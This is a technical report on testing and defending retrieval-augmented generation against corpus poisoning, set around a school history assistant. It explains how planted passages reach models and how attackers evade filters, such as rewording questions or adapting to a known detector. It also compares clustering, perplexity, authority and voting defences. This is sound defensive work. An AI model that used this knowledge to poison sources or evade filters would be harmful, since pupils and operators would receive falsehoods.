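Test passages that are too easy to recognise make a filter look better than it is. PoisonedRAG's code puts the target question at the start of every planted passage. Kumar and Sahaym (2026) found in *Ranking Is Not Deciding* that at least 8 of 21 published evaluations of defences used passages built this way. When they removed the question from the original passages, the retriever still found 93% of them, but the share that one filter missed rose from 19% to 76%. Before testing a filter, an operator should check how many test passages repeat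 the question word for word and whether they differ in length from genuine passages.

### What each measure counts

In this test, retrieval precision and recall count planted passages, so low figures are good, the reverse of an ordinary search test.

| Measure | What it counts | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval precision | Share of the top-k that the tester planted | One convincing passage can do harm at a low score |
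| Retrieval recall | Share of planted passages that reach the top-k | Which genuine passages they push out |
| Attack success rate (ASR) | Share of target questions that get the attacker's answer | Other wrong answers, refusals and slant |
| Accuracy on untouched questions | Share of correct answers where nobody planted anything | Damage confined to one topic or trigger |
| Refusal rate | Share of questions the system declines | Whether it was right to decline |
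| Stance shift | Average movement towards one side over many questions | Whether the original answers were fair |
| Rate of harmful or offensive answers | Share of answers that raters or a program flag | How serious each one is, and anything the raters fail to recognise |

Combining these measures can hide the problem. Liang, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *SafeRAG*, score retrieval as

$$RA=\frac{\text{Recall(genuine)}+\big(1-\text{Recall(planted)}\big)}{2}$$

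A retriever that finds every genuine and every planted passage scores 0.5, the same as one that finds nothing. Separate figures are more informative, and *Influence Factors on RAG Poisoning* (2026) reports them for exposure to planted text, refusals and attack success.

For a system that searches several times, the operator also has to decide what counts as retrieved. *Architecture Matters* (2026) counts only the first search's results for agents and logs the later searches. Another system in that study expands its first 100 results to about 2,600 passages. A planted passage can therefore be missing from the first 100 and still reach the model, so it is safest to record everything the model read.

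Refusals need sorting by reason, because a rise in refusals for lack of information can be a sign of a refusal attack. Indira Saravanan and Fraser separated these from refusals on safety grounds, using a model that agreed with human annotators on 85% of labels. Rates of harmful answers need a baseline measured with clean documents, because An and colleagues found that even safe documents can lead to unsafe answers.

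### Scoring long answers

The simplest way to calculate an ASR is to have a program search each answer for the attacker's phrase. This method can miscount in several ways, even when answers are short. Zhang and colleagues, who designed CorruptRAG, point out that a search for "no" finds a match in "I do not know". In one of the PoisonedRAG tests, Zou and colleagues found that the program counted a success when an answer gave the attacker's chosen name only as what would be true in an alternate universe. *Addressing Corpus Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on RAG Using Sparse Attention* (2026) notes that an answer can express the same meaning in other words, which can cause a program to miss a success.

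*Architecture Matters* uses a stricter rule, which counts an attack as successful only if the answer contains the false claim and does not give the correct one. But *PURPOSE* (2026) describes an answer that presented both 1850 and 1851 as correct, which string matching counted as a failed attack. In another case, the false answer happened to contain the correct word, so string matching recorded a successful defence even though the answer endorsed the falsehood. Such errors are more likely in long answers, which can mention a claim without endorsing it.

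Many researchers now have a second language model judge the answers. Lu and colleagues compared such a judge with the majority vote of three researchers on 300 answers, and the two agreed on 285. The judge counted 203 successes and the researchers 202, because the judge's eight false alarms and seven misses nearly cancelled out. The total was therefore more reliable than the verdict on any one answer. Lu and colleagues warn that the model and the researchers may share some errors. An operator should read a sample of the answers, including some that the judge passed.

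*SafeRAG* has a better method for long answers. People and a model prepare a list of true and false statements about the question. A second model then marks each statement as correct or incorrect, using only the system's answer. If the answer leaves out a fact, the second model has no basis for marking it correct and the score falls, so the method can detect omissions that a check of the answer's own claims would miss. For the Maji Maji War, the list would include the forced cotton-growing, the famine, the killing of missionaries and the Africans who fought for the Germans. The automatic scores matched human judgement in about 90–100% of cases, depending on the task. Someone still has to choose the statements, and a list of facts does little to measure emphasis or tone.

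### Rating harm and offence

Automatic judges disagree too often about harm for one of them to settle the matter. Researchers often measure agreement with Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

where *p*ₒ is the share of cases on which two raters agree and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. A value of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Indira Saravanan and Fraser got values of 0.47, 0.48 and 0.66 for the three pairs among their safety judges. The judges also had different blind spots. ShieldGemma, for example, flagged 0.2% of answers about fraud, while the other two flagged about 15%.

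To test for offence, the school needs human raters, some of whom should come from the communities that the answers describe. In the Hawai'i workshops, even teachers on the same island disagreed about the pineapple puzzle, so one representative is not enough. Raters should see clean and poisoned answers in random order without knowing which is which. They should also see the pupil's question and judge separately whether the answer contains offensive material and whether the answer endorses that material. Otherwise, an answer that quotes a hostile newspaper's insult to criticise it will look the same as one that repeats the insult as its own view.

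A majority vote can hide the most important result. Suppose three of 12 raters belong to the community concerned, and only those three find an answer demeaning. The vote is 9 to 3 in favour of the answer, but the school should report that 3 of 3 raters from the community and 0 of 9 others found it demeaning, along with the reasons the three gave. Low agreement may mean that the instructions were unclear or that people see the answer differently. A short discussion after everyone has rated alone can help show which is true, provided the school keeps the original ratings.

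### How much 100 questions can show

Suppose that the attack succeeds on 6 of 100 target questions. The observed rate is 6%, but another 100 questions would probably give a different number. A common way to calculate the range of plausible rates is the Wilson interval:

$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

If an attack succeeds on 6 of 100 questions, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate runs from about 3% to 12%. Ten successes in a second test of 100 questions would therefore be weak evidence that the system had become worse.

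An attack with a true success rate of nearly 3% could still produce no successes in 100 test questions. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing none is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3%. At that rate, if 120 pupils each asked two questions on the topic, they would get about seven false answers. In general, the upper limit on the true rate after *n* questions without a success is roughly 3/*n*, so lowering the limit to 0.3% takes about 1,000 questions.

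Asking 20 questions five times each gives less information than asking 100 different questions. The repeats show how much the model's answers vary, but they mostly depend on the same passages, as do rewordings of one question. The interval also accounts only for sampling error. It doesn't account for differences between the test questions and what pupils ask, or for an attacker who writes better passages than the tester did.

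### Retrieval, adoption and what to repair

Two systems can have the same attack success rate (ASR) for opposite reasons. In this invented example, the tester plants one passage for each of 100 questions, and a false answer counts as a successful attack only if the planted passage was in the model's input.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Questions for which the passage reached the model | 8 | 90 |
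| Answers that adopted the false claim | 6 | 6 |
| Adoption rate when the model read the passage | 75% | 7% |
| ASR | 6% | 6% |

System A's retriever kept out most of the test passages, but the model usually repeated the claims in those it read. An attacker who wrote passages that ranked higher could do much more damage. The operator should work on how the model handles evidence, for example by changing its instructions or adding correct sources on topics that have few. System B's model rejected nearly all the false claims, but its retriever let almost all of them through. Here it makes more sense to screen passages, improve the ranking or restrict who can add text. The operator should also check which six claims the model accepted, because they may all concern local history that no other passage covers.

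System A's 75% is based on only eight cases, so its 95% interval is wide, from about 41% to 93%. To measure adoption properly, the tester can skip retrieval and put the test passage directly into the context for all 100 questions. Liang and colleagues did this by adding their attack texts at three points: in the knowledge source, among the retrieved passages, and after a filter had run. Attacks generally did more damage when the texts were added later. When added to the knowledge source, texts that repeated only part of an answer had roughly a 50% chance of never being retrieved.

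### Four benchmarks

A benchmark is a published set of questions, documents and scoring rules that anyone can rerun. Three of the best known for RAG poisoning are SafeRAG, RAG Security Bench (Zhang, Xin and colleagues) and PoisonArena (Chen, Zhang and colleagues). *Worse than Zero-shot* (Zeng, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) introduces a fourth, RAGuard, which is built from real Reddit posts and contains no planted text. Two unrelated defences are also called RAGuard.

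| Benchmark | What it adds to the source | What it tests | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeRAG | Partial answers, contradictions, hidden advertising and fake safety warnings | 14 retrievers, filters and models, on 100 questions about Chinese news | All four kinds of text made answers worse |
| RAG Security Bench | 13 attacks that cause false answers or refusals | 7 defences and several RAG designs, on 15 datasets | Most attacks work well, but much less so when the source has more correct passages |
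| PoisonArena | Rival false answers to the same question, from 7 attack methods | Systems with several attackers at once | Success alone does not predict success against rivals |
| RAGuard | Nothing; the posts mislead without an attacker | 8 models, on 2,648 claims by US presidential candidates | Every model did worse with retrieval than without |

In SafeRAG, some small models were safer overall than GPT-4 and DeepSeek. Liang and colleagues suggest that stronger models respond more to the planted text. All the models are now old. In most of the tests, the system read only two passages, one of them planted. If a school's system retrieves five or ten, the planted text would have to compete with more passages.

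The most useful result for someone who maintains a collection comes from RAG Security Bench, where adding correct texts made poisoning attacks succeed less often. On Natural Questions, black-box PoisonedRAG succeeded 62% of the time with no extra texts, 11% with a moderate number and 3% with a large number. The prose version of CorruptRAG succeeded more often, at 88% with no extra texts, 50% with a moderate number and 20% with a large number. But these extra texts all helped to answer the test questions, and a school may struggle to find even two good sources on one village. The benchmark also shows that published attacks do not always work when tested elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues could not get *Phantom* to cause refusals on any of the five original datasets, and its planted passages were never retrieved for Natural Questions.

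PoisonArena deals with subjects on which several groups want different answers. White-box PoisonedRAG succeeded on 84% of questions alone but only 12% in competition, while an attack called GASLITE fell from 87% to 58%. Chen and colleagues summarise each attack's strength as a number θ, fitted so that the chance of attack *i* beating attack *j* is

$$P(i\succ j)=\frac{e^{\theta_i}}{e^{\theta_i}+e^{\theta_j}}$$

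GASLITE's θ was 1.69 and white-box PoisonedRAG's was 0.11, which gives GASLITE an 83% chance of beating it. But 12% is not reassuring for a defender, because when one attacker loses, the pupil may get a rival's falsehood instead. A school that expects competing campaigns should therefore count all wrong answers.

RAGuard is the closest test to the accidental pollution in a school's selected web pages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged 74.5% of the claims correctly without documents and 68.6% with five retrieved posts, while GPT-4o fell only from 67.3% to 65.9%. With only misleading posts, they fell to 36.0% and 46.0% respectively. These last figures are hard to interpret because a post was labelled misleading if it had led GPT-4 to the wrong verdict, so the test selects for posts that fool language models. In a comparison with four people and 64 claims, the two non-experts did better with the documents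 and the two experts did about as well as without them. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that four people are too few for a firm comparison.

None of the four measures whether an answer would offend the people it describes, so a school has to add that test itself.

### Fixed questions and unprepared defenders

Xu and colleagues found that 14 of the 15 evaluation studies in their survey mainly use questions or cases fixed in advance. The exception measures how much private text an attacker can extract, which is a different problem. PoisonArena partly moves beyond fixed questions by rewording them. A fixed list works for testing an attack that aims for one false answer, but it can't measure how far a one-sided worksheet would shift the answers to a term's worth of questions that nobody has asked yet. For that kind of attack, Xu and colleagues recommend measuring stance shift or refusals over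 a whole range of questions.

A school can come close to this with two staff members. One writes the test passages from the syllabus alone, and the other takes the questions from the following week's use. Neither sees the other's work until the passages are in the copy.

Researchers also seldom test a defence against an attacker who knows how it works. Xu and colleagues name only two defences, RobustRAG and RAGShield, as notable exceptions. Skipping this test can make a defence look far stronger than it is. When Kumar and Sahaym let an attacker adapt to their own detector, 97.7% of the poisoned documents got past it. A defence that blocks every poisoned document is still of little use if it also blocks the genuine ones users need, but 12 of the 21 evaluations Kumar and Sahaym examined did not report how often the defence rejected genuine documents at the setting its designers would use.

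The school should therefore repeat its test after telling the person who writes the passages which defences are in place. Xu and colleagues propose a minimum record for each result: what the attacker knew and could change, how much they could add, how the system was set up, whether the attacker adapted to the defence, and the effects on ordinary answers and speed, with a measure of uncertainty. These details matter because an ASR of 6% calls for a different response if a stranger achieved it with one worksheet than if someone who had read the filter's rules used 20 passages.

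## Screening documents before the model reads them

An operator can stop bad text from entering the knowledge source or filter it out after retrieval. Researchers have concentrated on filtering. In the survey by Xu and colleagues, 42 of the 64 attack papers mainly target the knowledge source before any search, but only 4 of the 56 defence papers protect or repair it at that stage. Two of those four trace bad answers back to the passages behind them. The other two cover admission and provenance (the record of where a passage came from, who wrote or changed it, and when). D-RAG decentralises provenance and access control, and *Proof-Carrying Answers* uses cryptography to tie an answer to its evidence. Tran and colleagues sort defences into retrieval, reranking, generation and tracing, with no stage for admission.

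One likely reason is that researchers can test a filter on public datasets, whereas an admission rule depends on an organisation's staff and files. The case for most admission controls is therefore based on how the attacks work, and few measured results support it.

### Controls at admission

| Control | What it stops | What gets past it | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved sources, stored as copies | Strangers' pages, new comments, lapsed domains | Errors already there at approval | Corrections wait until someone approves them |
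| Provenance record | False claims about who stands behind a passage | False text from a genuine source | A few minutes per file |
| Signed or fingerprinted versions | Silent changes after approval | Anything the approver missed | A new check after every harmless update |
| Delay before indexing edits | Vandalism that other people soon revert | Subtle errors that nobody notices | Good edits arrive late too |
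| Comparison of visible and extracted text | Hidden text | Visible falsehoods | Processing time and false alarms |
| Separate stores by level of trust | Weak sources pushing out strong ones | Bad text in a trusted store | Less relevant passages may fill reserved places |
| Review by subject teachers | Wrong dates, missing explanations | Plausible claims about obscure topics | Many hours of staff time |
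| Review by community members | Demeaning or distorted accounts | Problems on which reviewers disagree | Paid time for several people |

A delay works only if the loader chooses the right version. In the Wikipedia data that Carlini and colleagues studied, volunteers worked fast enough that waiting a day could keep out about 90% of the bad edits they eventually revert. But a loader that indexes yesterday's copy may pick up a bad edit that volunteers have since reverted. The loader should read the page's history and take the latest version that stood for a full day. A heavily edited article may have no recent version that lasted that long, and the school would then have to use an older one.

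A loader that deleted all invisible text would delete all the text in many scanned textbooks. It is safer to turn each page into an image, read the image with text-recognition software, and compare the result with the extracted text. Staff can then review the differences.

A digital signature shows that a file came from whoever holds the signing key and has not changed since it was signed, but it does not show that the file is accurate. If a publisher does not sign its textbooks, the school can record a fingerprint of each file when a teacher approves it. Somebody other than the uploaders should control those records, or an insider could replace both a worksheet and its fingerprint.

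Each passage needs its own provenance record, because splitting a document separates its passages from the information about their source. A useful record lists the original file and version, the address it came from, the uploader, the reviewer and the dates. The operator can also tell the model to trust this record over any endorsement in the passage itself, which should help against attacks such as AuthChain.

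Separate stores limit what one bad passage can displace. In the famine example, the planted web page pushed out passage E, the only one on food exports and relief policy. Suppose the school reserves two of the five places for textbooks, two for reviewed uploads and one for web pages. The model still reads A to E when there is no attack, and in an attack the planted passage replaces D, the web passage, instead of E. The false cause still reaches the model, but alongside four passages from better sources. But if the textbooks barely cover a topic, their two places would go to passages that are only loosely relevant.

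Review is the only control in the table that checks meaning, but it is slow. At ten minutes a file, a teacher would need 50 hours to review 300 uploads. It makes sense to start with topics that have few other sources, where a planted passage has the least competition. Reviewers should read the extracted text, and sometimes everything on one topic together, because the slant created by four accurate passages about potato blight would not show in any single file. Community review needs several people, for the same reason as the offence ratings described earlier.

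### Filters that look for odd wording

Once the retriever has found its candidates, the simplest filter measures perplexity, which is high when a language model gives the words of a passage a low probability. For a passage of *T* tokens,

$$\text{perplexity}=\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P(w_t\mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})\Big)$$

where *P* is the probability that the model gives each token *w*ₜ after reading the ones before it. The filter removes passages above a threshold, on the assumption that planted text reads oddly.

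Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Safeguarding RAG Pipelines with GMTP*, found that a perplexity filter removed at least 99.6% of planted passages when the attacker had tuned strings of tokens to the retriever, as white-box PoisonedRAG and *Phantom* do. Against Adversarial Decoding, which uses a language model to choose readable wording, the filter removed 55% on Natural Questions, 62% on HotpotQA and 21% on MS MARCO. Zhou, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *TrustRAG*, also found considerable overlap between the perplexities of clean and planted text. A perplexity filter would not flag a well-written worksheet that gives a false cause of the famine, but it might well flag a genuine Victorian letter or a badly scanned page.

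GMTP, the method that Kim and colleagues propose, looks only at the words that got the passage retrieved:

1. For each token in the passage, calculate how strongly a small change to it would alter the similarity score.
2. Keep up to ten tokens with the largest effect.
3. Hide each of these in turn, and have a small language model (BERT) estimate the probability of the original token in the gap.
4. Average the five lowest probabilities. Remove the passage if the result is below a tenth of the usual value for relevant passages.

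GMTP is based on the assumption that words chosen to make a retriever rank a passage highly fit poorly in their sentences. With the DPR retriever, the average probability was at most 0.06% for planted passages and about 14–34% for genuine ones. GMTP removed at least 99.9% of planted passages in all three attacks, including Adversarial Decoding. On Natural Questions, it cut PoisonedRAG's attack success rate (ASR) from 80.0% to 3.5%, while accuracy without an attack fell only from 59.5% to 56.5%.

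These results come from attacks that optimise wording for the retriever. Kim and colleagues did not test GMTP on naturally written false or biased text, and they expect it may struggle there. They also note that relevant passages can contain rare but important words with low probabilities. The names of villages, tenants and landlords are such words, so GMTP might remove local history more often than other material. GMTP also needs access to the retriever's internal calculations, which a commercial embedding service may not provide.

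Edemacu, Shashidhar and colleagues (2025), in *Defending Against Knowledge Poisoning Attacks During Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, look for passages that fit the question too well. A small model drafts an answer *a* from the question *q* and the passage *p*. The filter then calculates

$$\text{density}=\frac{\sum_{w\in (q\oplus a)\cap p}\text{freq}(w,p)}{\text{number of unique words in }p}$$

where the sum counts how often words from the question or draft answer, or words close to them in meaning, occur in the passage. It removes passages with a high density, because PoisonedRAG packs both the question and the false answer into a short text. But a good textbook summary does much the same with the true answer. Chang and colleagues found that self-contained passages help the truth compete with falsehoods, so a school that rewrote its textbook passages in this way could make them more likely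 to fail the filter.

### Filters that compare passages with each other

TrustRAG is based on the observation that passages planted for the same question tend to resemble each other. It uses k-means clustering to sort the retrieved passages into two groups by their embeddings, then looks for a suspiciously tight group. Before removing that group, it checks how much wording the passages share, to avoid discarding genuine passages that were merely grouped with a planted one. In a second stage, the model writes what it can about the question from its training alone, compares this with the remaining passages, and discards material that conflicts or looks malicious.

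Zhou and colleagues tested both stages against PoisonedRAG on Natural Questions, with Llama 3.1 8B as the generator. The table gives the ASR.

| Poisoning rate | No defence | Clustering only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (one planted passage) | 73% | 50% | 9% |
| 40% | 93% | 2% | 1% |
| 60% | 97% | 3% | 1% |
| 80% | 98% | 19% | 1% |
| 100% | 98% | 6% | 2% |

Clustering does little against attacks such as CorruptRAG and AuthChain that need only one planted passage, because a single passage doesn't form a cluster. Most of the protection in the first row came from the model's own knowledge. Llama could answer 70% of these questions without any documents, so its knowledge was a good check on what it retrieved. That check would work poorly for obscure facts, such as the number of evictions in one village.

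Studies report conflicting results on how TrustRAG affects accuracy when there is no attack. In tests by Zhou and colleagues, Llama's accuracy on clean Natural Questions passages rose from 71% to 82% with TrustRAG. When Kim and colleagues used it with the older Llama 2 7B, accuracy fell from 59.5% to 36.0%. The older model's weaker knowledge may explain part of the difference, but operators can't assume they will get the better result.

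The choice of clustering algorithm can greatly affect how well a filter works. *Rescuing the Unpoisoned* (2025) compared three algorithms in its defence, RAGDefender, using a heavily poisoned test on Natural Questions. The average attack success rate over six models was 6% with agglomerative clustering, 16% with k-means and 44% with DBSCAN. Attackers can also combine several methods of making poisoned passages. According to *ShieldRAG* (2026), the resulting passages share no consistent features, so clustering filters have difficulty removing them all. *GuardRAG* (2026) retrieves extra passages and removes duplicates before it looks for suspicious clusters, which at least stops copies of one claim from filling the context.

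GRADA relies on nearly the opposite assumption, that genuine passages resemble each other and the planted one stands apart. Zheng, Gema and colleagues (2025), in *GRADA*, connect every pair of retrieved passages *i* and *j* with a link of strength

$$w_{ij}=\max\big(\text{sim}(i,j)-\alpha\,[\text{sim}(i,q)+\text{sim}(j,q)],\;0\big)$$

where sim measures similarity, *q* is the question and α is 0.4. The subtraction penalises passages that mimic the question. Suppose two textbook passages have a similarity of 0.8 to each other and 0.6 to the question. Their link has a strength of 0.8 − 0.4 × 1.2 = 0.32. A planted passage with a similarity of 0.9 to the question and 0.5 to one of the textbook passages gets 0.5 − 0.4 × 1.5 = −0.1, which becomes 0, so the two have no link. (These values are invented.) Each passage then repeatedly passes part of its score along its links, as in PageRank, the algorithm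 that Google used to rank web pages. GRADA retrieves ten passages and keeps the five with the highest final scores.

GRADA cut PoisonedRAG's attack success rate from 55.7% to 3.0% on Natural Questions and from 59.0% to 10.0% on HotpotQA, with one planted passage per question and GPT-3.5 as the generator. It takes about 0.05 seconds per question and needs no extra calls to a language model. Two general-purpose rerankers lowered the rate far less in the same tests, unlike the fine-tuned ones described earlier.

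Without an attack, accuracy on HotpotQA fell from 64.3% to 50.0%. HotpotQA questions need facts from articles on different subjects, and an article may be essential without resembling anything else in the results. The same is true of Passage E, on food exports, among passages about blight. On Natural Questions, where one passage often holds the whole answer, accuracy rose slightly.

Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that GRADA works only when planted passages are a minority. If most of the retrieved passages repeat a falsehood in different words, the genuine ones become the outliers. TrustRAG can still work when most passages are planted, as long as they form a tight group, but it might also remove two editions of a textbook because they share most of their wording. These filters do little about slant, because accurate passages from one side of a dispute can look like any other group of passages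 that agree.

### Weighting sources by authority or rank

Other filters ask where a passage comes from. Jia, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *AuthRank*, score documents by how much later work builds on them. A language model compares pairs of similar documents and judges how far the newer one continues the older one. That judgement becomes a link from the newer document to the older, with a weight between 0 and 1. The authority α of document *i* is then

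$$\alpha(i)=\frac{1-\beta}{n}+\beta\sum_{j\to i}\frac{w_{ji}}{\sum_{m} w_{jm}}\,\alpha(j)$$

where *n* is the number of documents, β is 0.85, and *w*ⱼᵢ is the weight of the link from *j* to *i*. Each document shares its authority among the ones it builds on, in proportion to the weights. The system retrieves twice as many passages as it needs, keeps the half with the most authority and shows the model their scores.

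On MS MARCO questions with one to five planted documents each, the method improved accuracy by about 10–15% in most cases. In a small demonstration with reports about hacking groups, Jia and colleagues planted ten passages for each of five questions. The system answered four correctly. For the fifth it retrieved only planted passages, all with low scores, and declined to answer.

A correct source that nothing else builds on also gets a low score. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this but did not measure how often their method suppresses such sources. For the Maji Maji War, generations of books may build on official German reports, while none build on a newly recorded family account from southern Tanzania. AuthRank could rank the family account low even if it is right. Its adjustment for age would be worse still for a history course, because with the setting Jia and colleagues used, a document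 loses 1% of its authority for each month past a chosen age and has none left 100 months past that age.

Authority scores can also be attacked. Jia and colleagues assumed that the attacker did not know about the scoring, and they name forged authors and groups of mutually supporting documents as likely ways to evade it. They also saw false links form between clean and planted documents, largely because the planted ones also contained true statements.

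*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) combines retrieval rank with a check for contradictions. The model answers the question from each passage separately. A second model compares every pair of answers, and the system finds the largest set of passages whose answers do not contradict each other. If two sets are equally large, it chooses the one with higher-ranked passages. The model then uses only the chosen passages to write the final answer.

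Shen and colleagues prove that, if an attacker controls at most a fifth of the passages and the second model rarely errs, the chance of a planted passage getting through shrinks rapidly as the number of passages grows. With 16 genuine passages and 4 planted ones, the second model must meet a strict limit, wrongly reporting a contradiction in no more than about 3% of pairs of genuine answers. The model they used is about 91% accurate on ordinary test sentences and 70% on deliberately hard ones, but those figures combine all types of error, so they do not show whether it meets the limit.

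The method also assumes that a passage's rank indicates its reliability. That is reasonable for a web search engine with decades of defences against spam. But the history assistant's retriever ranks by similarity alone, and PoisonedRAG's passages often come first. A school using this method would need to rank passages by how much it trusts their sources, with textbooks at the top. It would also need to decide how to handle disagreements among historians, because the method treats a minority interpretation as a contradiction and may drop it.

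### Several filters together

*TRIS* (Bin Munir, Ononto and colleagues, 2026) applies three filters in sequence. The first embeds 50 retrieved passages with a different encoder, sorts them into three clusters and keeps the largest. The second drops passages whose opening words nearly repeat the question. The third has a language model answer the question from its own knowledge and drops passages that strongly contradict that answer.

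The first two filters cut black-box PoisonedRAG's attack success rate on Natural Questions from 67% to 3%. The check for repeated questions accounted for nearly all of this drop, cutting the rate to 4% on its own. When Bin Munir and colleagues reworded the question inside the planted passages, that check caught almost nothing, and the success rate with the first two filters was 32%. Using the third filter as well lowered it to 15% but added 16–19 seconds per question.

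Against the reworded attack, the first filter removed about 17 of the 50 passages per question. About 2.5 of those were planted, so it removed roughly six genuine passages for each planted one. In total, it removed nearly a third of the genuine passages and still let half the planted ones through. Many of the genuine passages it removed were probably of little use, since a question seldom has 45 good sources. But if a question is about a village that only one passage covers, a nearly one-in-three chance of losing that passage is serious.

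The third filter keeps a passage when the language model is unsure. On ten questions about events after the model's training, the filter made no judgement and removed none of the 50 clean passages. This avoids wrongly removing new or local material, but the filter also protects such material least.

In RAG Security Bench, Zhang and colleagues found that detection filters made little difference to most of the attacks they tested. Defences that combined detection with changes to the prompt or system did better, but only partly stopped the attacks. Xu and colleagues argue that many filters still search for anomalies, even though new attacks produce fluent text that fits the collection. They recommend relying more on provenance, on how a passage behaves across many questions, and on how much it changes the answer.

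### Why toxicity filters do badly on history

A toxicity filter scores text for insults, threats and hatred, and removes what exceeds a threshold. It can miss much of the prejudice in historical writing, which is often politely worded. For example, a passage might claim that the habits of the Irish poor had left them unable to manage without help. This contains no insult, but it blames the victims of the famine much as a hostile newspaper did.

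The *EduZone* tests suggest that filters are weakest on this kind of text, since even the best one let through much more misinformation than biased content. *EduZone* counts misleading framing as misinformation, and polite prejudice in a history answer often takes that form. The Hawaiian pineapple puzzle would be even harder to catch. The tests used chatbot conversations, so the results may not carry over to source documents.

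Filters can also remove text that a teacher needs, such as an insult that a textbook quotes to criticise it. If the loader has separated the quotation from the commentary, the filter may correctly identify the passage as insulting but fail to detect that the book criticises it. Lowering the threshold to catch more politely worded prejudice will usually remove more of these quotations as well.

The choice of filter also matters, because the safety judges in *RAG-Safety-Bench* often disagreed. Those judges scored answers rather than source documents, and there seems to be no published error rate for document filters on school history sources. A school can get a rough error rate by running a filter on 30 hostile sources with their commentary, 30 polite but prejudiced passages and 30 ordinary ones. The test should include passages exactly as the loader split them.

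### A layered choice for the history assistant

The school can put most of its effort into admission, where a person can check a passage once instead of a program judging it for every question. A reasonable arrangement would be:

1. Index stored copies of approved pages and files, with a provenance record for each passage and a comparison of visible and extracted text.
2. Have a subject teacher read each new upload, and ask several community reviewers to read the material on disputed or painful topics.
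3. Reserve two places for textbooks, two for reviewed uploads and one for web pages.
4. Retrieve about 20 candidates, merge near-duplicates and use a reranker.
5. Let automatic filters remove passages only from the web store. Passages that they flag in other stores go to a reviewer and stay in use meanwhile.
6. Use a toxicity filter to alert reviewers. Block automatically only material such as instructions for self-harm, and set separate limits for younger pupils.

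The fifth step follows from the cost of mistakes. If a filter lowers accuracy on ordinary questions by *c* and the ASR on attacked questions by *r*, it prevents more wrong answers than it causes only when the share of attacked questions is above

$$t=\frac{c}{c+r}$$

This treats all wrong answers as equally bad. The table applies it to published results, using 240 questions, as in the earlier estimate for one topic.

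| Filter and test | ASR without and with the filter | Accuracy without an attack, before and after | Extra wrong answers in 240 ordinary questions | Break-even share, *t* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GMTP, Natural Questions | 80.0% → 3.5% | 59.5% → 56.5% | 7 | 4% |
| TrustRAG as Kim and colleagues ran it, Natural Questions | 80.0% → 11.5% | 59.5% → 36.0% | 56 | 26% |
| GRADA, HotpotQA | 59.0% → 10.0% | 64.3% → 50.0% | 34 | 23% |
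| GRADA, Natural Questions | 55.7% → 3.0% | 58.6% → 62.0% | None | 0% |

The tests used 100 to 200 questions per dataset, so differences of three or four points may be due to chance. Still, few schools would expect attackers to target a quarter of all questions. A planted falsehood may also do more damage than an ordinary error, since a whole class could be misled in the same way. If the school counts a planted falsehood as five times as bad as an ordinary error, the break-even share for GRADA on HotpotQA falls from 23% to about 6%.

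Automatic deletion looks worse when planted passages are rare. Suppose 4 of the source's 4,000 passages are planted, and a filter catches 90% of planted passages but also flags 3% of genuine ones. It would flag about 120 genuine passages and 3 or 4 planted ones, so about 97% of its deletions would be mistakes. A teacher who spent two minutes on each flagged passage could check them all in about four hours.

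The school should also record which passages the filters and reviewers reject, and whose accounts those passages come from. If they reject 5% of the passages from official reports on the Maji Maji War and 30% of those from Tanzanian families, the screening slants the lesson.

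## Limiting the effect of a bad document, tracing it and removing it

Some bad passages will get through any screening. An ordinary RAG system puts them in the same context as the genuine ones, where a single planted passage can lead the model to treat the rest as out of date. An operator can limit the damage by having the model process each passage separately, or by checking the passages against each other and against what the model learned in training. If a false answer still reaches pupils, the school has to find and remove the passage that caused it and correct what the pupils learned.

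### Answering from each passage separately

*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proposed RobustRAG, in which the model answers the question separately from each passage or small group of passages, and software then combines the answers. A single planted passage can therefore spoil only one of the answers.

The simplest way to combine the answers from separate passages is a vote. Suppose a pupil asks an assistant a multiple-choice question about the year blight first struck Ireland's potatoes, and the assistant uses five passages. An attacker plants one that gives 1847, which displaces the lowest-ranked genuine passage and leaves four. If three of those give 1845 and the fourth gives no date, 1845 wins by three votes to one, and nothing the attacker writes in that one passage can change the result. But if the attacker plants three passages,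 only two genuine ones remain, and 1847 can win by three votes to two.

In general, let *n*₁ be the number of remaining genuine passages that support the leading answer, *n*₂ the number that support the runner-up, and *k*′ the number of planted passages. The leading answer is certain to win if

$$n_1-n_2>k'$$

| Planted passages | Genuine passages left | Votes needed if the genuine passages support no other answer | Can the guarantee hold? |
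|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 | Yes |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | Yes, if all three agree |
| 3 | 2 | 4 | No |

The guarantee protects whichever answer leads among the genuine passages, even if that answer is wrong because two worksheets copied the same mistake. It is also harder to achieve when an attacker rewrites passages the assistant already uses, because each rewritten passage can move a vote from the correct answer to the false one. The lead among the original five passages then has to exceed 2*k*′.

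Votes don't work for free-text answers, because "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest" would count as different answers. One version of RobustRAG therefore extracts keywords from each separate answer, counts each keyword once per answer, and drops those below a threshold. The model then writes the final answer from the remaining keywords, without seeing any passages. A threshold of two would remove a false cause of the famine that appears in only one passage, but it would also remove food exports, a true cause that only passage E covered in the earlier example.

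Xiang and colleagues designed another version for longer answers. At each step, the model estimates the probability of every possible next token from each passage separately, and the software adds up the estimates. If the totals for the two leading tokens are too close, the software uses the token the model would choose without any documents. This version requires access to the token probabilities.

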